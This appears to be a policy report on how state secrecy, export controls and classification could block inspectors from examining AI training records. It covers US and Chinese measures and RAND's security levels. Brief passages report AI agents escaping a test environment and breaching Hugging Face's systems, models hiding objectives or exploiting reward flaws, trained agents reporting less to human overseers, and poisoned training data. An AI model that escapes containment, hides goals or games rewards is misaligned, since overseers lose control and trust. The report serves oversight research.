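# Classified and export-controlled AI training methods as an obstacle to inspection

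## What inspectors need to see and what government secrecy adds

Several plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI) rely on inspectors who can find out how a developer trained a model. An inspector here is anyone with authority to examine a training run or its records for compliance, whether a state official, a member of an international body or a private auditor. The rules they check might limit the data a developer uses, require safety measures during training, or permit narrow tools while forbidding autonomous agents. Governments and researchers have also proposed protecting training methods as national-security secrets, which could make it a crime to show them to an inspector. Inspection and secrecy rules would cover the same documents, so anyone designing an inspection has to know which documents matter and who could lawfully withhold them.

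### How training produces a tool or an agent

A language model consists of model weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy and run. Training adjusts the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Many developers now add mid-training on selected material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate worked examples. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training recipe is the full set of choices about data, algorithms, reward signals, training environments, settings and the order of stages.

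*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a typical sequence. The company trained an existing model on 1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) to imitate a larger one, then later on 65.4 billion tokens of software material: code repositories, commit histories, build logs and records of agents at work. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning came afterwards. In a comparison that held the fine-tuning constant, the software stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, from 48.4% to 61.8% under one agent program. A developer can therefore prepare a model for agent work well before reinforcement learning begins. Developers have published little about mid-training, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), so outsiders know little about how this preparation is done.

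A narrow tool returns an output for a person to act on, while an agent takes the action itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) defines an agentic system by its technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks autonomously, and distinguishes it from a chatbot by its direct access to code, files, browsers and outside services. The difference is one of degree, since some programs propose an action and wait for approval, some finish well-defined subtasks alone, and some run continuously unless a human overrides them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent" either. An agreement that permits tools and forbids agents would have to draw its own line, preferably in terms an inspector can look up, such as how many steps a training episode runs, which tools the model may call and what earns a reward. These features characterize agentic reinforcement learning,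 in which a model acts over many steps in an environment and training rewards the outcome.

### Why testing the finished model may not settle the question

The easiest check is to test the finished product. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why checks on public products are not enough. Some uses never reach the public, and a dishonest developer may recognise a test and fake the result. Testing also shows how a model behaves but not how it came to behave that way. If its safeguards are weak, someone may have removed them by fine-tuning, or they may never have worked.

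Results also depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to tools and to other copies of itself. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small company, with one copy as chief executive hiring up to eight others. With eight hires, the model did better than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which shares the same base model, did worse on 12. An inspector who tested each model alone would have seen little sign that one developer had trained for teamwork. An inspector could also wrongly conclude that a general model was trained as an agent, because it may do passably in a good harness without such training.

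There is some direct evidence that inspectors benefit from access to more than a model's outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a single auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only the query interface did not. The paper's own experiments had more mixed results. Access to a model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported false responses, but for measuring bias in a classifier it mattered less than extra queries and computing power. The experiments did not vary access to logs or documentation, so they do not measure the value of training records.

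### Six records of a training run

An inspector who wants to know whether a developer used agentic reinforcement learning would ask for the data manifest, the reward code, the list of training environments, the compute log, saved checkpoints and a sample of training episodes. The public Avalon recipe shows roughly what these records would contain.

The data manifest lists the datasets and how much of each went into every stage of training. These proportions can reveal what a model is being trained to do. When the small model *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) was fine-tuned, agentic data rose from 5.7% of the mix in the first stage to 68.9% in the last, before a round of agentic reinforcement learning. But a manifest can also reveal little. Zarov and colleagues deliberately kept their fine-tuning set small, at 38,374 examples, and left the model to learn the rest through reinforcement learning.

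Reward code is the program that scores the model's attempts, and it comes closest to a written statement of what the developer wanted. For a tool that suggests one correction at a time, the code might compare a single answer with a reference. Avalon's code added up everything the organisation earned over a whole episode. It subtracted points for failed tool calls and for hiring fewer agents than the budget allowed, and in several environments it excluded attempts that earned nothing, to discourage inaction. Such rules seem to have no purpose in a tool. Omissions also matter. No reward encouraged Avalon's agents to report problems to humans, and such reporting fell persistently in two of three oversight scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the missing reward explains the decline, but they did not isolate the cause.

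The environments are the simulated workplaces and games in which the model acts. Avalon had 147, with an emphasis on long tasks such as quantitative finance and rebuilding software projects in another programming language. They contained 2.2 million tasks, but the model trained on only 30,509 of them, and the sampling changed during training. The list alone would therefore mislead an inspector, who also needs the number of attempts for each entry.

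A compute log records which chips ran which job and for how long. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe its main use, compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of chip activity, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The log provides at most hints about whether a job trained an agent. Avalon's episodes ran under a time limit that rose from two hours to just over five on a standardised clock, much longer than most single answers need. Small runs are harder to verify. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they warn that sampling methods may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. A developer might be able to turn a permitted model into an agent below that threshold.

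Saved checkpoints are copies of the weights from successive moments in training. Running the same test on all of them shows when a behavior appeared, which is how Zarov and colleagues traced the fall in reporting. An inspector can also use an earlier checkpoint as a reference. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with such a reference to infer whether particular prompts were used in reinforcement learning, though prompts that the earlier model already handled well leave only faint traces. Scores from early checkpoints need caution because, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, proxy measures on base models did not reliably track results after later training.

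Training episodes are the most direct evidence of the six. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends logging each one in full, including what the model generated, which tools it called, what they returned, the score from each part of the reward, and the version of the reward code. When a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, its reward goes up, so the fault is visible in the transcript but not in the total reward. An episode with hundreds of tool calls would also quickly answer the tool-or-agent question. A large run produces too many episodes for anyone to read, so the inspector works from a sample, much as *ReplayAudit* (2026) re-runs only selected intervals of training.

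A record cannot show on its own that it is genuine. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that an intact chain of digital fingerprints in a tamper-evident log shows that nobody altered the record later, but not that it came from the claimed training run. Much of the records' value therefore comes from checking them against each other. The episodes' scores should match what the reward code produces, their environments should appear on the environment list, and the training hours should fit the compute log. Each record that a developer withholds makes the others easier to fake.

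### Three grounds for refusing access

Some developers publish most of what inspectors need to see. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released its training data, code and stage-by-stage checkpoints so that outsiders can retrace the training. Developers of closed models do not publish these materials, and they can refuse an inspector on grounds of trade secrecy, export control or classification.

A company may share its trade secrets with anyone it chooses. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts for the British defence institute RUSI, with support from Google. They describe companies as worried mainly about reverse engineering, tampering and leaks of intellectual property, and they list contracts among the remedies. A confidentiality agreement can work for trade secrets because the company consents to the inspection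 and can sue if the inspector reveals them.

However, the owner also sets the terms of inspection. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Existing access schemes may also miss the records that matter most for agents. Hurel and colleagues' list of access types includes full training data and hardware specifications but has no entry for reward code or reinforcement-learning environments, although "comprehensive development documentation" might cover both.

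Export control can take the decision to give a foreign inspector access away from the company. It requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or persons, and US law also treats release to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. Anthropic called the rationale wrong but complied, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that it took the models offline. The Commerce Department backed the order with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With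 Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. During those eighteen days, no contract between Anthropic and a foreign inspector could have made access lawful without the government's permission. The order covered finished models, but the legal position would be the same for training records.

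Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret. It bars citizens as well as foreigners from access unless they hold a security clearance, which is the government's finding that it can trust a named person with secrets up to a given level. In the United States, disclosing classified information to someone without authorisation can be a federal crime, regardless of any agreement between the two parties. A developer willing to show inspectors its reward code could therefore be prosecuted for doing so if the code were classified. Whether a state can classify a method that a private company invented is a separate legal question. Companies and auditors can settle trade secrecy between themselves, but inspecting export-controlled or classified methods requires the state to be a party to the arrangement.

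### Four things a state can make secret

How much an inspector loses depends on what the state protects: the training recipe, the weights, the model's capabilities, or the standard used to judge the model. The table shows how protecting each one would probably affect the six records. These assignments are judgements, and a government could protect more or less than the table assumes.

| What the state makes secret | Records lost | Records that survive in part |
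|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Data manifest, reward code, environment list, sampled episodes | Compute log (totals only); checkpoints (for separate tests, without their place in the sequence) |
| Model weights | Saved checkpoints | Sampled episodes (in small numbers) |
| Capabilities | Sampled episodes; saved checkpoints, since running one reveals its abilities | Environment list (minus entries that name a sensitive skill) |
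| Standard of judgement | None | None; all six remain, without a yardstick |

Secrecy over the recipe does by far the most damage to inspection. A state would impose it to protect algorithmic insights, RAND's term for techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, and those techniques are in the same files that distinguish an agent's training from a tool's. Secrecy over the weights does much less damage, because inspectors can receive the manifest, reward code and environment list without them. Episodes are a partial exception, since a rival can train on a model's outputs. Zarov and colleagues started Avalon's training with examples from another developer's model, GLM-5.2, so a state that guards weights has reason to limit access to transcripts as well.

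A government might hide capabilities, such as hacking skill, because they amount to a weapon. The United States has gone further and classified the test used to measure them. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, told agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define that term. Developers may not know beforehand whether their model meets the threshold, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Campus Technology reported in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that by August the White House had introduced the review, in which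 agencies would evaluate models before wider release.

Participation is voluntary, but the government's own evaluators may learn a good deal from it. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies that join could face more probing questions about architecture and training data. An outside inspector sees neither the companies' answers nor the classified threshold. The order deals with cyber abilities and does not cover agentic training, but a rule about agents could also use a classified threshold. An uncleared inspector with all six records could then describe the training run in detail and still be unable to say whether it broke the rule.

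## What has been proposed and done to keep training methods secret

Several writers and advisers have urged the United States to guard training recipes as national secrets. Governments have publicly done much less. The United States has classified a test of hacking ability and asked companies to pause some code-breaking research, and China controls the export of listed technologies. The proposals still matter for planning inspections because they indicate what a developer or state may one day refuse to show.

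### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that protecting what he called algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting model weights, because the weights most worth stealing did not exist yet, while researchers were already developing the methods to produce them at companies with ordinary start-up security. He thought those methods could be as valuable to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had wrongly ruled graphite out, and their program came to depend on scarce heavy water.

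Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to work in rooms built for classified material, with security clearances, strict internal compartments and help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. He accepted that this would slow research, and thought all companies would have to accept the delay together because none would volunteer for it while its competitors carried on. He also linked secrecy to safety, since a country with a comfortable lead would have time to work on safety problems. Outsiders would need inspections to tell whether the leading country was using the time that way.

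In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. The recommendation focused on money and speed, and set no rules for classifying training methods. But the Manhattan Project was also highly secret, and a program modelled on it would probably involve classified contracts.

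For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed people from AI companies, data centres and the intelligence community. They concluded that existing facilities could not keep out a determined state. They argued that a government-backed project would have to build in security from the start, or its rivals would be able to steal the technology it developed. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, so readers cannot easily check it.

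### RAND's study of what protection would take

None of this advice specified in much detail what protecting a method would involve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets this out for the research organisation RAND. It defines algorithmic insights as including model designs, reinforcement-learning methods and ways of selecting data, but not weights, raw datasets or general knowledge that is already public.

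Such insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers also increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year. Together, these changes raised what the study calls effective compute around fifteenfold a year. A thief who takes a method, rather than the weights of one working model, can apply it to every later model, given enough chips, data and skilled engineers.

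Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their findings on a literature scan, interviews and the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts rated whether each kind of attack was feasible for attackers of differing strength and whether defences would stop it. The team converted the answers to five-point scores and adjusted the defences where the two sets of scores did not match. The results are therefore informed opinion rather than measured rates of theft. The panel also leaned heavily towards security, with four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in espionage through human contacts, but only one participant from AI research and one from AI safety. It was better placed to judge how well a defence works than how much it would burden researchers.

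The study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacking AI systems themselves, manipulating people, gaining indirect access to data or networks, getting physical access, and tampering with suppliers. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights supplied 38 of them. The six additions are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that causes a model to leak information later. Most of the six would be useless for stealing a huge file of weights, but they work for methods because a valuable method can be short enough to explain in a phone call.

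The team then described five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes that the weights are suitably protected.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring of key devices; no public access to internal test models |
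| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing; encrypted devices; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal sensitivity labels; compartments with codewords; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; separate encryption for each compartment; two-person access; travel and publication review |
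| 5 | A top-priority state operation: 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Clearances from a single country; isolated, shielded buildings; no remote work; one compartment per person |

Level 3 is demanding, but defence contractors already work in a similar way. The company sets its own sensitivity labels, which do not have the legal force of government classification. It screens new staff, spot-checks desks and devices, bans removable drives and has people sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Software records what passes from one compartment to another.

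At level 4, staff need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company reviews their papers and social media posts. They cannot use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. Guards may search them as they leave, and the most sensitive conversations take place in soundproofed rooms. Level 5 adds facilities built to the US intelligence community's standard for its most closely held information, separate suppliers for different compartments, and possibly living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that levels 4 and 5 might require government help and years of preparation.

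In a fictional example from the study, Dr Chen, who selects training data, needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, she receives only a sanitised summary, through a channel that logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe, and a security officer reviews the summary before someone brings it to her on removable media.

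### What these defences would do to an inspection

A summary is good enough for Dr Chen because her colleagues have no reason to mislead her, but an outside inspector has to consider that the developer might. The RAND study has no role for outside auditors who check compliance with a rule about training. The closest role is the independent assessor at level 4, who tests whether information can escape from a compartment. That assessor could find the compartment secure without learning whether the company was training an agent. At level 5, access is limited to people cleared by one country, and information is not routinely shared with foreign governments or foreign staff. This would normally exclude international inspectors and domestic ones without clearance. The study also lists consultants and sham research partnerships as routes of attack, so a company following it would have reason to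 be wary of visitors with technical questions.

Some of the defences would damage the evidence inspectors rely on. At level 4, the company plants "canary traps", which are slightly altered versions of training recipes, settings or internal documents that reveal who leaked them. An inspector who found a discrepancy between two copies of a recipe could not tell whether it was a security measure or a falsification, and a dishonest developer could pass off a falsified record as a canary trap. Working copies of sensitive data also expire automatically at level 4. From level 3 onwards, the company's systems assemble the sensitive parts of a job only when it runs, then remove or lock the result. An inspector who arrived a month later might find no complete recipe.

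Other defences would also help inspectors. Level 3 requires a list of compartments, the systems in each and the people allowed in, which an inspector could use to decide where to look and whom to ask. Level 4 requires access records to be stored on media that nobody can overwrite, and builds of key software that independent parties can reproduce exactly. These measures would make it harder to substitute false records later, but would not show that the original records were accurate. An inspection agreement would work best if the parties signed it before the company installed such a system. The agreement could then require the company to keep certain records for a fixed period and to deposit a sealed list of its canaries.

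Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately did not say which insights deserve protection. They say it is highly contested whether sharing general methods widely does more good or harm, and they leave companies to weigh how large an insight is, who needs it, how visible it is from outside and how long it will stay valuable. A government could cite the study on what it would take to hide agentic reinforcement learning from a foreign intelligence service, but not to support a claim that the method ought to be hidden.

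### US government steps since June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Besides ordering the classified test of cyber ability, he told agencies to design a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which could prevent an agency from sharing what it learns with an outside inspector. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it contains no provision on training methods.

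Three days later Trump issued a related memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service says it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Companies would probably need this kind of help to reach RAND's upper levels. But as described, the memorandum does not make anything a company knows secret.

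Officials finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The test and the threshold are classified but the framework is not, as both Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) pointed out. A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast something merely because it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. When the White House presented the final version to companies in early August, it did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so those present had to rely largely on memory.

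People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art", and exempts open models (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds or which trusted partners get early access. US allies outside the process do not know these details either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

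An employee who disclosed the classified threshold could face prosecution, while one who described the unclassified framework from memory would probably risk no more than a breach of whatever confidentiality terms the company had accepted. An inspection agreement could therefore require companies to reveal the framework's rules, but not the threshold unless the government agreed.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

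Government involvement then extended beyond tests and thresholds to research inside the companies. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian AI testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it.

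VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. But sources in a Reuters story published the same day, which ran in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three had paused, Anthropic since October, and that Google had almost stopped its research in November. On 2 December the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important encryption protocols were weaker than people had believed. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

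The NSA is considering three longer-term measures, according to the two anonymous sources in the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency has shared the proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for contractors doing sensitive official work, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

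Keeping a weakness in encryption secret would not by itself hide how a developer trained the model that found it, but the clearance rule could. If a company trained a model to attack ciphers, the government might let only cleared staff see the environments and reward code, which would reveal a good deal about the methods. Developers mix many kinds of task in one run, so if just one of Avalon's 147 environments had dealt with code-breaking, a cautious lawyer might have withheld the records of the whole run. An inspection agreement should therefore require developers to store records of sensitive tasks separately, so that they can withhold those records and still show inspectors the rest.

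VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He did not name the models, say how many there were or explain the administration's reasons. If the report is right, the review is less voluntary in practice than the June order suggests. An inspector might then find that a developer had abandoned or changed a model for a reason the developer was not allowed to disclose.

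### China's controls on technology and travel

China has relied mainly on export control. Its commerce and science ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, they added several AI items to the restricted list, including interactive AI interfaces and personalised content recommendation. Those entries describe applications and do not cover the training of general-purpose models itself. But the know-how behind a listed application may include parts of its training method, and a Chinese developer would then need a licence before sharing them with a foreign inspector.

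The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had also advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information. RAND includes strict travel policies at level 4, among the defences against foreign intelligence services. Because of such travel limits, an inspector might have to interview the engineers behind a training run in China, where officials could more easily sit in.

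Chinese developers have published a great deal despite these controls. For example, one Chinese team disclosed the share of agentic data in the fine-tuning of its model Nanbeige4.2-3B.

### No known classification of general training methods

There is no public evidence that any government has classified general methods for training AI models, including agentic reinforcement learning. The table lists what governments have restricted so far.

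| Step | What it makes secret | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Standard of judgement: the cyber test and its threshold | Classified; companies take part voluntarily |
| US review framework, August 2026 | Standard of judgement: the rules of the review | Unclassified but unpublished |
| NSA request for a pause, autumn 2026 | Capabilities: progress in code-breaking | Request |
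| NSA proposals, December 2026 | Capabilities, and possibly the recipe for code-breaking models | Under consideration |
| China's export catalogue, 2020 revision | Training recipe, where it forms part of a listed technology | Licence needed for export |
| China's travel advice, 2025 | Training recipe, as knowledge in researchers' heads | Official advice |

The June order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models dealt with finished models, so it does not change the answer. The lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring, because governments do not always announce what they classify, and the NSA's discussions with the companies stayed secret for months. Methods that agencies develop for their own military or intelligence programs may well be classified already. But if a commercial developer told an inspector today that its ordinary method of training agents was classified,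 the claim would have no known precedent, and the inspector would have good reason to ask for the order behind it.

### Whether secrecy preserves a lead

Secrecy protects a lead only until someone else has the same idea. In the cryptography episode, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently of each other. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, objected to the NSA's plan because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The two companies share a country and a labour market, so their experience is weaker evidence about how soon a Chinese laboratory would catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

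Defenders of secrecy can reply that rediscovery takes time and money that theft would save. A laboratory knows which approaches fail, and a rival cannot learn that by studying the finished product. The graphite story fits this argument well, because publication would have corrected a German mistake. But it is a favourable example, and a rival that publishes good work of its own may have fewer such mistakes to correct.

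How much a thief would gain depends heavily on how far ahead the victim is. Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones, according to Wheatley. If methods improve threefold a year, 90 days of progress is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much computing power. A tenfold advantage, the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate, would require a lead of about two years. This calculation is rough because it uses an average from 2012 to 2023, and because a 90-day gap between models reflects differences in chips and data as well as methods. A single breakthrough could also improve methods far more than the average. Still, anyone arguing for level 5 secrecy over general methods needs to show that the lead in methods is much longer than 90 days or that one particular secret is exceptional.

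The Chinese company DeepSeek is an example of how hard such cases are to interpret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it to show how better methods can make up for fewer chips. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, excluding earlier research, and analysts put its total hardware spending well above $500 million. Its results were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, which supports the view that methods are worth stealing. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success at least partly to algorithmic innovation, and if DeepSeek did that work itself, American secrecy would not have prevented it.

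Much of the method for agentic training is already public. Published recipes for Avalon, Nemotron and Nanbeige cover data, training stages and, in Avalon's case, rewards. Classifying the general method now would mostly protect recent refinements. An inspector trying to tell a tool from an agent rarely needs those refinements, and a developer could disclose the episode lengths, permitted tools and broad purpose of the reward without revealing its most efficient training technique.

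Another objection is that secrecy slows down defence. People who run computer systems cannot replace weak encryption if nobody tells them it is weak. After the announcement of 2 December, Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. But a warning can tell people what to replace without explaining how to break it, so the value of warnings does not justify publishing everything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly thought officials were right to decide who sees code-breaking work and when, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue". He described encryption as a special case, and his argument does not easily apply to training methods in general.

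The harm to research is harder to dismiss. American AI companies employ people from all over the world, and cybersecurity experts warned that a clearance rule could bar foreign staff from continuing work they had written, according to Wheatley. One source said Anthropic's researchers were privately very frustrated by the pause, and there was concern that it would let Chinese laboratories catch up. RAND's experts generally did not dispute the need for strong security or the heavy burden it imposes, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth that burden. Aschenbrenner's answer is that every American company should accept the same delay. This addresses competition among those companies, but not competition from a foreign laboratory that keeps working at full speed.

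Placing the secrets with the government also creates risks. The NSA both protects communications and breaks into them, and Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can never be sure which side of the agency is making the decisions. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. VandeHei, however, argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption emergency. If he is right, that is a reason to involve the agency in testing, but it does not settle whether other inspectors should be kept out.

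## Whether a private training method can be classified

Officials probably cannot classify a training recipe under existing law if a US company designed it with its own money and staff, and without using government secrets. That can change if the company takes a defence contract, learns classified facts from an agency, trains on nuclear-weapons information or applies for a patent. Congress could also pass a new law, within the limits of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An inspector who is told that a recipe is classified therefore needs to know which law the claim rests on and what brought the recipe under it.

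### Ordinary classification requires a government stake

US agencies classify most of their secrets under an order that President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The office that oversees the classification system publishes the text, as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

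- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official reasonably expects disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

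The order appears to be still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), which went to the president in August 2025, cites it as its basis. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) mentions no replacement for the order and reports that an official advisory body was still studying reforms to the system in May 2026. A president can rewrite the order without Congress, so anyone drafting an inspection agreement should check its current wording before relying on it.

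A training recipe could meet most of these conditions. The category for scientific and technological matters is broad, and an official could argue that disclosure would do damage by helping a rival state train comparable models with fewer chips. The hardest condition to meet is the government's stake in the information. If a company developed a recipe itself with its own money, the recipe is not owned by the government and was not produced by or for it, so it could be classified only if it were under the government's control.

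The order does not define control, but its definition of agency records suggests a meaning. That definition includes a contractor's or grantee's records only if the contract or grant puts them under the agency's control. On that reading, an agency controls a training recipe if a contract lets the agency decide who sees it. The government might argue more aggressively that the power to regulate a company is enough. That seems far beyond the order's purpose, because officials could then classify the files of almost any regulated business. The argument would be stronger if Congress required developers to hold a licence to train large models, because the definition of records also mentions licensees.

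Private researchers once had more explicit protection. President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying the results of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in them, unless they drew on classified information the developer had already received. The clause appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' critical report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Obama's order has no equivalent among its rules on what officials may classify. A company today has to rely on the general requirement that information be owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the government, and "control" is a looser term than "proprietary interest".

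The current order forbids classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This would help protect a university group's research into why reinforcement learning works. It would offer less protection to a company's reward code, which is engineering for a product. A government that treats AI as a strategic technology could also argue that the link to national security is clear. Officials are also barred from classifying information to restrain competition or conceal violations of law, but an outsider would struggle to prove that an official had either purpose.

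### Contracts and classified tests

A company that trains a model for a defence agency produces information for the government, so the agency can classify it. If the company believes that new results need classification, it must safeguard them and promptly send them to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. An inspector who arrived during that period could expect to be refused access, even if the agency later found nothing to classify.

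If a company adapts its commercial model for military planning under a government contract, the data, environments and rewards it creates for that purpose belong to the contract work. The general recipe it already had does not become government information merely because a government customer benefits from it. But the contract might give the agency rights over the whole system, and engineers might store both sets of files together. Defence contracts that involve classified information come with a standard form, DD Form 254, that sets out the security requirements. An inspector should ask for this form before accepting that the whole recipe is off limits.

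Classified information can also enter a privately funded training method without a development contract. Under the order's rule on derivative classification, anyone who restates or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, without a new decision by an official. Suppose a company takes part in the government's classified test of hacking ability and learns how its model failed. If an engineer then builds a training environment based on that failure, the environment might reveal part of the test and need the same marking. In that case, the company could not show the environment to an uncleared inspector, even though it owns the training method.

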